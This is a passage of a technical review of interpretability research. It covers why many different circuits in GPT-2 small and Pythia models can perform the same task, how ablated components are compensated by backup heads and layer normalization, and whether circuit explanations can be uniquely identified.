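2. That block feeds the value input of head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). The value input determines what a head passes on, but not where it attends.
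3. The head feeds the output.

The wiring suggests how such a small circuit could work. Wang and colleagues had classified head 10.7 as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of whichever name it attends to. In the intact model, it attends mostly to the correct name and so lowers that name's logit. In the three-edge circuit, no information reaches the inputs that steer its attention, so it has to attend equally to all positions. Because "John" occurs twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, the head should lower the logit of "John" more, which leaves "Mary" ahead. This explanation is inferred from the wiring, not from an experiment. If it is right, the circuit gets the answer through a shortcut in which the head favors the correct name instead of suppressing it.

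The researchers also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input to MLP block | 99.9% |
| MLP block to head | 99.9% |
| Head to output | 99.8% |
| Input to MLP block, MLP block to head | 31.3% |
| Input to MLP block, head to output | 31.4% |
| MLP block to head, head to output | 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is indispensable. Removing one edge blocks any signal that has to pass through all three edges in the chain, yet it barely affects performance. The intact model therefore can't depend on the chain as a whole, and the damage from removing a second edge must involve other routes through the model. The damaged model favors the wrong name about two times out of three, whereas guessing would be wrong half the time, so removing the edges does more than deprive the model of information.

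The three edges are hard to replace as a group. When Chen and colleagues removed them from the sheaves they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded all three from a new search, the search found no sheaf with accuracy above 80%.

The search succeeded again once Chen and colleagues split the task by the order of the names. In one half, the prompts have the form "John and Mary ... John gave a drink to", and in the other, the first two names are reversed. They conclude that the core seems essential only when researchers combine the two kinds of prompt. But each half is a much easier task, because the answer is always the second name in the sentence in the first half and always the first name in the other. A circuit could succeed by copying the name from a fixed position, without detecting which name occurs twice. Finding such circuits therefore doesn't show that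 the model has another way to do the full task.

### Why many circuits can give the same answer

Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's score on a prompt, a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions, and many different sets of edges can have the same sum. For example, if 20 edges each contribute a whole number from 0 to 10, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them but only 101 possible totals, from 0 to 100. At least 1,830 of the choices must therefore have the same total.

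Two circuits can give the same answer even if their totals differ slightly, as long as the right name leads by a wide enough margin. If enough circuits have nearly the same total, some of them must share few edges, because only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given one.

This makes multiple circuits plausible, but it is far from proof that GPT-2 has them. Two circuits have to match on every prompt in the test. In the example, two prompts allow 101² = 10,201 combinations of totals. Three allow more than a million, which exceeds the number of circuits, so a match is no longer guaranteed. The formal proof treats each component as either on or off. GPT-2 small has 156 components, so it has at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. If the score on each prompt could take 100 distinguishable values, a match would be guaranteed for at most 22 prompts.

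The proof has two other weak points. Two circuits with matching totals agree with each other, but both could be wrong, and the proof needs a separate assumption to rule this out. The proof also assumes that contributions are additive. This is reasonable for small changes, but a sheaf search removes about 97% of the edges, and each component's output depends on its input.

### Does the intact model use these circuits?

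Chen and colleagues argue that their sheaves differ from backup heads, which become important only after other heads are damaged, because the sheaves are already active when the model runs normally, but their results cast doubt on this argument.

Removing the sheaf of 1,158 edges lowers accuracy to 46.2%, even though 1,193 of the other sheaf's 1,289 edges remain. Removing the larger sheaf, which leaves the smaller one mostly intact, lowers accuracy to 45.8%. If the model ran two mechanisms side by side, the remaining one should still produce most of the answers.

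One likely reason is that both sheaves depend on some of the same edges. The search couldn't find a good IOI sheaf without the three-edge core, so both probably contain at least part of it, and removing either sheaf would then disable the other. The remaining 30,000 or so edges may also interfere with the second sheaf, which worked alone only because the search had turned them off. In either case, the sheaves are not independent mechanisms. The search also favors this outcome because it is partly optimized to make the rest of the model fail.

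A sheaf therefore shows that a model can perform a task using only certain edges, with all others switched off. In normal use, the components those edges connect also receive input from thousands of other edges and may behave quite differently, as head 10.7 probably does.

### How arbitrary choices change the circuit

Some of the variety comes from the search methods. ACDC, the automated method that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, works backward from the output and removes edges that barely affect the result. It usually visits the heads within a layer in order of their index numbers, which are arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues changed only this order, they got circuits that averaged 353 edges but had only 174 in common. They also got different circuits from edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients, when they replaced the names in the prompts.

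The overlap between circuits also depends on the training target. A third method, Edge Pruning, learns which edges to keep much as the sheaf search does. When Chen and colleagues trained it only to favor the right name, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When they trained it to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. They attribute the increase to edges that preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with the task. But we would also expect this increase if more circuits can meet a looser target. Similarly, far more of the pyloric models passed the looser standard than the stricter one. Even the stricter target doesn't single out one circuit, since a pair with an overlap of 34% still differs in most of its edges.

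Mahale (2026) measured the combined effect of such choices in *Explanation Multiplicity* by running 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Fewer than half produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. Among the circuits that did, the median overlap between pairs was 4%. The most common kind of circuit (41%) was large and mostly in early layers, and the second most common (28%) was small and mostly in late layers.

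Mahale also checked whether the circuits made mistakes on the same prompts, and found that their mistakes overlapped barely more than they would by chance. He takes this as evidence against the circuits being interchangeable versions of one mechanism. The test can't show much for many of them, because a third had only ten edges and the smallest got barely half the answers right. That is close to guessing, so their mistakes would overlap only by chance anyway. The larger circuits are more informative, since some were right about 95% of the time and their few mistakes still fell on different prompts.

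Better methods remove some of this instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that the usual gradient-based scores treat a component's activation as if it changed at a constant rate between the corrupt and clean inputs. Their alternative tracks how the activation changes, and its circuits were at least as stable when they drew new prompts from the same set. In image models, *Certified Circuits* reports a procedure whose circuits overlapped by more than 95% between runs with different random seeds. But a repeatable procedure may still find only one of several circuits, since a procedure that always chose the first working circuit in alphabetical order would also be perfectly repeatable.

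Improving the search can't remove all the variation, because some of it comes from the inputs. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), the importance of an edge varies from prompt to prompt even when researchers measure it by exact intervention rather than with gradients. For example, Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit from GPT-2 small for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task, and found that the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits in different groups shared almost nothing, although those within a group overlapped substantially.

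### Phantom specialization

Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences in structure reflect differences in computation. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then ten unrelated words, then "A B C" again, and has to predict "D". The actual prompts used a five-word prefix. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they appear in Pythia's training data. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words, so only the inputs change. They added a fifth condition that mixed the bands and drew three independent samples per condition. They then used ACDC to extract one circuit per sample from each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

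Someone who compared only the circuits' edges might conclude that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. Two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and in the larger models the circuits for rarer words had more edges. In Pythia-1.4B, only 15% of the edges that ACDC selected in any condition appeared in every condition.

The researchers then tried each circuit on the other bands, which they call a transfer test. In a more precise version, they started with the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges that ACDC had selected for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. Edges specialized for rare words, for example, should help mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by an average of 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 on other bands. Adding the same number of random edges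 raised it by one point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialized but function generally.

Repeating the search within a single band gave equally varied circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in the circuits from all three samples. Yet a circuit from one sample did almost exactly as well on another sample's test prompts as on its own. Much of the apparent difference between bands therefore also appears when only the sample changes.

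The circuits have a common core only if it can include edges that some working circuits lack. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges that appear in all five conditions recover just 14% of the circuits' accuracy. The edges that appear in at least three of the five close at least 99% of the gap, and the same is true of the other models except the smallest, where the estimate is too noisy to use. This core includes most of the heads known to perform copying, which are those that attend to the previous word and those that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it.

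The way researchers evaluate circuits can hide the fact that a network has several for the same task. In an edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry information from the original prompt. In a source-level evaluation, a component with even one selected edge can use all its outgoing edges. Source-level evaluation is common in circuit research and much more lenient. In Pythia-1.4B, it raised the accuracy of the strict core by 85 percentage points. It would also make it hard to distinguish two circuits that have mostly the same components but different edges, like the sheaves in GPT-2.

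### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

A finding of no difference means little if the tests cannot detect one, so Makou and colleagues created a test case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. One cue requires the model to copy a word from the prompt, and the other requires it to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads from the later layers impaired copying but spared the memorized answers, and removing MLP blocks did the reverse.

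In these six models, the same search and transfer tests clearly separated the two rules. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% between samples, while circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect a separate mechanism for each condition, at least in small models trained to have separate mechanisms.

But a network could also have two mechanisms that both work under every condition, like the two paths in the logic-gate device. Both would pass any transfer test, so the test wouldn't reveal that there are two. The evidence from Makou and colleagues rules out large differences in how the models copy rare and common words, but it doesn't show that the models have only one way of copying.

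Another of their experiments has a similar limit. They replaced the model's internal state at the last position with the state from a prompt in another frequency band. The model then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model, just as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B, where the model may already have computed the answer. The experiment therefore shows that the models represent the result in the same form for rare and common words, but they could have computed it in different ways.

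Makou and colleagues also point out that ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all positions in the text at once, so it would miss a case in which two bands use the same edge at different positions. When they repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, the edges specific to one band again helped almost as much on the other bands. All of this evidence comes from one family of models and from changes in word frequency.

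### When circuits fail to transfer

Larger changes to the prompts can give different results. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the complexity, grammar or subject matter of four tasks, for example by using three people in the IOI sentences instead of two. They extracted a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Of 136 pairs of circuits, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither.

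Transfer in only one direction is hard to interpret. The circuit for a complex variant may contain everything the simple variant needs, plus some extra steps, in which case the two share a mechanism. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Edge overlap would have been a poor way to find them, since their median overlap was 45%, compared with 54% for the pairs that transferred both ways.

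Rai and colleagues also showed that one circuit can contain two mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with a task of identifying which object is in which box, and extracted a single circuit from the mixture in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, where 1 would match the full model. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit combined edges from both. A researcher who treated the mixture as one task would have seen a faithful circuit and no sign that it contained two mechanisms.

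### Components and neurons

The size of the parts also affects how much circuits seem to overlap. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, first from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, then from the individual units (neurons) inside the MLP blocks. They tested whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts recur across prompts, and specific, meaning that removing it hurts its own task more than others.

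For each prompt, they took the 10% of parts with the highest scores as that prompt's circuit. They defined the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. When the parts were whole components, the task's circuit typically covered 89% of a single prompt's circuit, but removing it hurt its own task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. When the parts were neurons, it covered only about 4% of a single prompt's circuit, but removing it hurt its own task 29 points more than removing another task's circuit did.

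The component circuits were consistent largely because they contained the same MLP blocks regardless of the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Two circuits may therefore share components only because the model uses those components for nearly everything. Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani removed the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25% on average.

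In one comparison of two scoring methods, component circuits found for the same task by different methods had an overlap of 0.23. Circuits found for different tasks by the more widely used method had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method thus affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

### What the disagreement turns on

None of these researchers would treat the circuit found by a single search as the only one for a task. Chen and colleagues and Makou and colleagues interpret their circuits similarly, as samples from a larger set that can all do the task. They differ mainly in what they count as a mechanism. Chen and colleagues count any subgraph that does the task alone, so two such subgraphs with few common edges are two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues want evidence that the circuits compute different things, and they see no reason to count more than one mechanism when the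 circuits transfer freely between conditions.

The tests also differ. Makou and colleagues replace the edges outside a circuit with values from a similar prompt, which leaves the rest of the model in a fairly normal state. When they used zeros instead, the circuits in the three largest models fell to near chance, so they don't work by the standard for a sheaf. The sheaves haven't been given a comparable transfer test. Both sheaves in the main IOI pair score 100%, but on prompts from the same templates, so there are no errors to compare. Prompts with three names or unfamiliar wording might show whether the two fail differently, as heating did for the crab ganglia.

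Makou and colleagues write that the variety could come from unstable searches, from several small subgraphs that can each reproduce the behavior, or from independent pathways in the model. They think their evidence directly supports the first two explanations but is only compatible with the third. To show independent pathways, they write, researchers would have to remove several circuits in a targeted way. A model with two independent pathways should keep working after losing either one and fail after losing both. The IOI sheaves don't fit that pattern, because removing either one makes the model fail. GPT-2 small contains many subgraphs that can do the IOI task alone, but nobody has yet shown that any two of them are independent mechanisms in the intact model.

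## Why does a behavior often survive when a part that drives it is removed?

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, three name mover heads write the correct name to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched the damaged model for heads that directly affect the output and found new ones, the eight strongest of which they called backup name movers. Later parts of the network make up for the loss within a single run, which researchers call self-repair. This differs from relearning, which takes further training, because the weights stay fixed.

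In the undamaged model, four of the backups behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the wrong name, and one follows the subjects of clauses. They do the same job as the name movers only when the name movers are removed, so this is a case of degeneracy rather than redundancy, in which the backups would be spare copies.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

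### The hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a larger model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 prompts that required recalling a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer with that layer's output on other prompts.

Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to a token's logit with everything else unchanged. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can calculate this without removing the layer. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they remove the layer and let later layers respond. The gap between the two is the self-repair. For example, if a layer has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later layers have made up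 0.3.

When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit of the model's top choice. Part of this came from another attention layer whose contribution grew, which they called the Hydra effect. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower that logit but lowered it less once the attention layer promoting it was gone.

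Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout may have encouraged it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network by accident, which would also favor networks that still work without those parts.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied the removal of single attention heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens from a standard training dataset and models from several families. On average, the network partly made up for the loss of many of the later heads. But the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss, so that removing a head that supported the right token made the model predict that token more strongly. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

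### Repair without a backup

Some self-repair involves no other component at all. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size, a step called layer normalization. A head that supports the model's prediction usually writes in a similar direction to other components, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which magnifies everything that is left. If the divisor is S before the removal and S′ after it, Rushing and Nanda show that

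change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The logit falls by less than half the head's direct effect, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure. The clearest examples come from the last layer of Pythia models. These models run each layer's attention heads and MLP block in parallel, so only normalization follows the last heads, yet some self-repair occurs.

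A behavior can also survive because removing a part stops later parts from suppressing its effect. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons in several models. In Llama-7B, they removed one late head and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. On over 40% of these tokens, a single neuron compensated for at least a tenth of the lost direct effect.

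It is debatable whether this should count as repair. If the neuron subtracted the full x, removing the head would change nothing, but the head would have had no net effect on that logit in the intact model either. Ablation would then be accurate, and the direct effect would be misleading. With a true backup, ablation is the misleading measure, because the intact model does rely on the removed head.

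Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed the heads that fetch the correct name on the IOI task and measured how much of the repair came from released suppression, from changes in all other components, and from normalization. When they removed ten of these heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, the repair totaled 0.97 logits. Released suppression contributed 0.32, changes in other components 0.51, and normalization 0.14.

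They then compared six Pythia models. Removing ten heads damages some models more than others, so they estimated each model's repair at the same loss of direct effect, 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters made up 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the one with 12 billion made up only about 0.12. One reason is that the larger model had less suppression to release, about 0.2 logits compared with 1.1 in the smaller model.

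Backup heads still compensated in the larger model. In a separate test with a loss of about 0.85 logits, its logit difference fell by 0.58. With the most responsive backup heads held at their normal outputs, it fell by 0.88. In the smaller model, holding the backup heads fixed increased the drop by only 0.15, and also fixing the suppressing heads increased it by another 0.65. The smaller model therefore compensated mostly through reduced suppression.

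If this trend held generally, single ablations would mislead researchers less in larger models. But Gupta and colleagues studied only one task, and the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla recovered far more of what it lost on factual prompts than Pythia models of similar size did on IOI.

### When single ablations mislead

A simple example is a network that scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. Its two parts, A and B, can combine in three ways. In an OR combination, the network works as long as either part remains. In an AND combination, it needs both. In an additive combination, each part contributes half of the score. The table shows how much the score drops after each removal.

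| Combination | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A researcher who removes one part at a time would conclude that neither part matters in the OR case. In the AND case, the separate losses add up to 2, which is twice the most the network can lose. The separate losses add up to the loss from removing both parts only in the additive case.

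Real heads fall between these cases. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed GPT-2 small's name movers and backups together and found 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. If the effects simply added, the ratio would be 1. The three-edge IOI circuit also has an OR-like pattern, since removing any one edge did almost no harm but removing any two did a great deal.

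One remedy is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. It removes the parts one by one in every possible order and averages the damage that each part's removal adds. In the OR case, removing A first adds no damage, and removing B afterward adds 1. In the reverse order, removing A adds 1. Each part therefore gets 0.5, and neither looks irrelevant. In the AND case, the first removal adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each part again gets 0.5, as do the additive parts. Shapley values correct the error in the OR case, but they don't show how the parts combine, because all three cases give the same values.

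They also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation for GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads would have to cover all 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, about 2 × 10⁴³, so researchers have to sample. Testing every pair (10,296) or triple (487,344) is feasible. But if any one of three parts can produce the behavior alone, removing two of them leaves the behavior intact, so tests on pairs miss all three. The IOI task has three name movers and eight backups, and there are about 9 quadrillion ways to choose eleven heads from 144.

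### Searching for AND and OR

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids testing combinations of parts by patching in both directions. Most circuit searches use noising, which starts from a clean run and inserts corrupt values. If parts A and B are joined by OR, corrupting A changes nothing, because B still carries the signal. Denoising starts from a corrupt run and inserts clean values. Restoring either part alone then brings back the output, so the search finds both. If A and B are joined by AND, noising finds both because corrupting either one breaks the output, while denoising misses them because restoring only one doesn't fix it.

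The researchers therefore run both searches. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do.

This also helps explain why the circuit a search finds depends on the order in which it tests edges. A method that tests edges one at a time in a clean run discards the first OR edge it tests, because removing that edge has no effect. It keeps the last one, because the behavior now depends on it. Changing the order changes which edge is kept, so some of the variation between ACDC's circuits may have come from OR combinations.

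The researchers tried their method on GPT-2 small with IOI and two other tasks. Removing a circuit found by the combined search did more damage than removing one of the same size found by noising alone, and the combined search's circuits varied less between runs. In the IOI circuit, the edges joined by OR came almost entirely from heads with the same role, while those joined by AND usually came from heads with different roles. This is good evidence that the labels are meaningful, because the method didn't use any information about roles. But the labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some additive edges will be labeled AND. The researchers kept the same number of edges in both searches, which is a sensible but arbitrary choice.

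Patching in either direction can miss a backup that is inactive in normal runs, because corrupting the backup changes nothing and restoring its clean value adds nothing useful. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can get exactly the same score as an irrelevant component under any method that scores components one at a time in the intact model.

Their solution is to measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set of heads, and to rank the heads by how much their effect grows. In the OR example, B's effect grows from 0 to 1 when A is removed. In the AND example, it shrinks from 1 to 0. An irrelevant part's effect stays at 0. Measuring the 141 heads other than the name movers takes 284 evaluations.

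This ranking placed a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

The method needs a known set of heads to start from, and it has worked less well elsewhere. In 11 of 12 tests on several types of head, the scores were positively correlated with how much each head contributed to the repair, but the average correlation across all 12 was only 0.12.

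### Backup or side effect?

A model never loses an attention head in normal use, so it is hard to see why training would provide a replacement. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair had a purpose. They became more cautious after finding that normalization contributes to it, since normalization divides by the size of the residual stream whether or not a head has been removed. They warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of ablation, which can put a network into internal states that no input would produce.

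Some ablation methods disturb the network more than others. Rushing and Nanda tested one attention head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalization divisor shrank on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, and on 91% when they replaced it with the head's output on unrelated text. They recommend avoiding zeros or holding the normalization fixed.

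When Gong and colleagues held normalization fixed, the documented backups still showed about 80% of the growth in their effect. When they removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The backups therefore do much of the repair, which normalization alone can't explain.

But a head can compensate for a removed component without having developed for that purpose. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already respond to the component's signal in normal runs. Ablation only changes that signal and doesn't switch on anything new.

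To test this, the researchers had four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved the activity of these core neurons in steps from its normal value to its value on the partner statement, rather than deleting the neurons, and measured how much later components contributed at each step. The contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then rise, while that of a component with a fixed response should change in a straight line.

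Lines fitted at three steps predicted the two steps in between well, with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably. As the core signal weakened, 52 of these moved toward supporting the correct verdict and 16 moved the other way. However, each measurement is an average over hundreds of pairs of statements. If a component switched on at a different signal level for each pair, the average could also look like a gradual slope.

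Ahmad and colleagues also tested the IOI circuit. Of the ten heads they could reach, seven responded linearly to the signal, and all seven contributed more as it weakened. They call such components counterweights and conclude that apparent backup is the release of an opposition that was always there. This seems only half right for the backup name movers. Gong and colleagues report that these heads were active before any ablation, but that as a group they already favored the correct name by 0.57 logits, which rose to 1.68 after the name movers were removed. A head can contribute more as the signal weakens without having opposed the answer before.

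In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence that opposition is part of normal operation, because they found it without removing anything. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to cancel part of the previous layer's output. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly, and reducing it weakened the opposition. The pattern was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B and had begun to appear about a fifth of the way through, so models learn it. But it doesn't occur in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backups there.

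Rushing and Nanda suggest another explanation that would fit GPT-2. Perhaps each layer improves a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. An early layer might write a signal that a name is needed. The first head able to supply the name does so and marks the task as done, so later heads with the same ability stay inactive. If the first head is missing, the signal remains and a later head responds. In support, they found that the backup heads began to copy names when given the input that normally goes to the name movers. But heads that attend to the previous word or continue a repeated pattern didn't seem to have replacements.

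If this explanation is right, the backups are an alternative last step in the IOI circuit rather than a second circuit for the whole task, because they respond to the same signal as the name movers.

Weaker damage can help show whether self-repair depends on extreme states. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model to low precision, so the heads still ran but less accurately. Together the heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. Repair therefore doesn't require complete removal, although the team deliberately made the rounding crude.

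A more convincing test would leave the network intact. Researchers could look for ordinary sentences in which the name movers contribute little and check whether the backups contribute more. If they do, the compensation is part of how the model normally works. If it appears only after an ablation, it is more likely a side effect. Rushing and Nanda saw the backups copying names in ordinary text, but they didn't report whether the name movers were inactive at the time.

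## Can the tests for a mechanistic explanation pick out just one?

Self-repair can make an ablation misleading, but even if every ablation were accurate, several explanations of the same behavior might pass all the tests. That would be a failure of identifiability. In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of data, so that enough data would reveal the true value. When a loaded truck is weighed, the scale shows the total weight but not the separate weights of the truck and its load. Weighing the loaded truck repeatedly makes the total more precise but doesn't separate the two weights, whereas weighing the truck empty does.

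For a neural network, the explanation takes the place of the parameter, and the tests take the place of the data. Méloux and colleagues use this comparison to ask whether interpretability researchers' own criteria guarantee a unique explanation.

Philosophers of science call the general problem underdetermination. W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that we can never test a statement against experience by itself, only together with many other beliefs, so a failed prediction always leaves a choice about which belief to give up. In most sciences it is hard to tell whether two theories fit all possible evidence equally well or whether no one has thought of the experiment that would distinguish them. This is easier to tell for a very small neural network, because researchers can try every input and list every candidate explanation.

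### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit and then work out what its parts do, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then search the network for a place where its steps could happen.

They tried both strategies on a small network trained to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With the first, they found 85 circuits that made no errors, each with about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of roughly 45,000 circuit-interpretation pairs. With the second, they considered just two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect placements for them in the network.

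A hand-built network shows how such numbers can arise. It has inputs p and q and four ReLU units, h₁ to h₄. Its output is ½h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, which counts as 1 if it is above ¼.

| p, q | h₁ = ReLU(p + q) | h₂ = ReLU(p + q − 1) | h₃ = ReLU(p − q) | h₄ = ReLU(q − p) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

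The first two units can do the task alone, with the others set to zero, and so can the last two. Six of the 15 non-empty subsets of the four units are perfect circuits: these two pairs, the full set, and three of the four sets of three.

A single circuit can also have several interpretations. In the circuit made of h₁ and h₂, the natural reading is that h₁ detects "p or q" and h₂ detects "p and q". The output step could then be "the first but not the second" or "exactly one of the two". These differ only when h₂ is on and h₁ is off. No input produces that state, so comparing inputs with outputs cannot show which interpretation is right. A researcher can create the state by running the network on (1, 1) and replacing the value of h₁ with its value from the run on (0, 0). The output becomes −1, which counts as 0, so "the first but not the second" is right.

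The example also shows why we shouldn't take the raw counts too seriously. Four of its six circuits are a smaller working circuit plus unneeded units. Adding a fifth unit with no effect on the output would double the number of perfect circuits to twelve, and adding ten such units would raise it to 6,144, without adding any new way to compute XOR. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only in units they don't need.

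### When is a circuit unique?

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, looks for conditions that make circuits unique. The researchers trained small networks on Boolean tasks and varied the architecture and training. Networks with larger hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits, as we would expect if spare units add optional parts. Training methods that favor sparse networks were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

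Task complexity strongly predicted the numbers of circuits and pathways. Simplifying the task led networks to use a single causal pathway, but with more and more redundant circuits. The two numbers can therefore move in opposite directions, and a researcher who counted only circuits would conclude that the simplest tasks have the most mechanisms. The result also suggests that when a network of fixed size has to learn several functions at once, each function should have fewer working circuits, because the network has less room for optional parts.

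All these networks are tiny, and their tasks are unusually easy for an explanation to fit by accident. An explanation of XOR only has to get four cases right. An explanation of IOI has to fit thousands of sentences, which rules out many more candidates, but a language model also has far more candidates to begin with. It is therefore unclear whether the problem gets better or worse with size. Exhaustive enumeration is impossible in a language model, so the evidence there is indirect. Makou and colleagues take their interchangeable circuits in Pythia models as a sign that the problem persists up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits with few shared edges that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small also suggest that it occurs in language models.

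*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) comes closer to enumerating the alternatives by testing every subset of the group of neurons that a demonstration on a pretrained model would report. The tests covered three families of models answering ordinary questions. Alternative subsets that could do the same job were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This may be because a small effect is enough to change a low-confidence answer, so more subsets can produce a large enough effect.

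### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

The second strategy needs a test of whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The most developed test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose this theory as a foundation for the whole field. They want to rule out "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. A high-level algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if intervening on the algorithm's steps has the same results as the matching interventions on the network.

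Take a task in which the network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or both don't. A plausible algorithm has three steps:

1. Set B₁ to 1 if the first pair matches and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set B₂ in the same way for the second pair.
3. Answer yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

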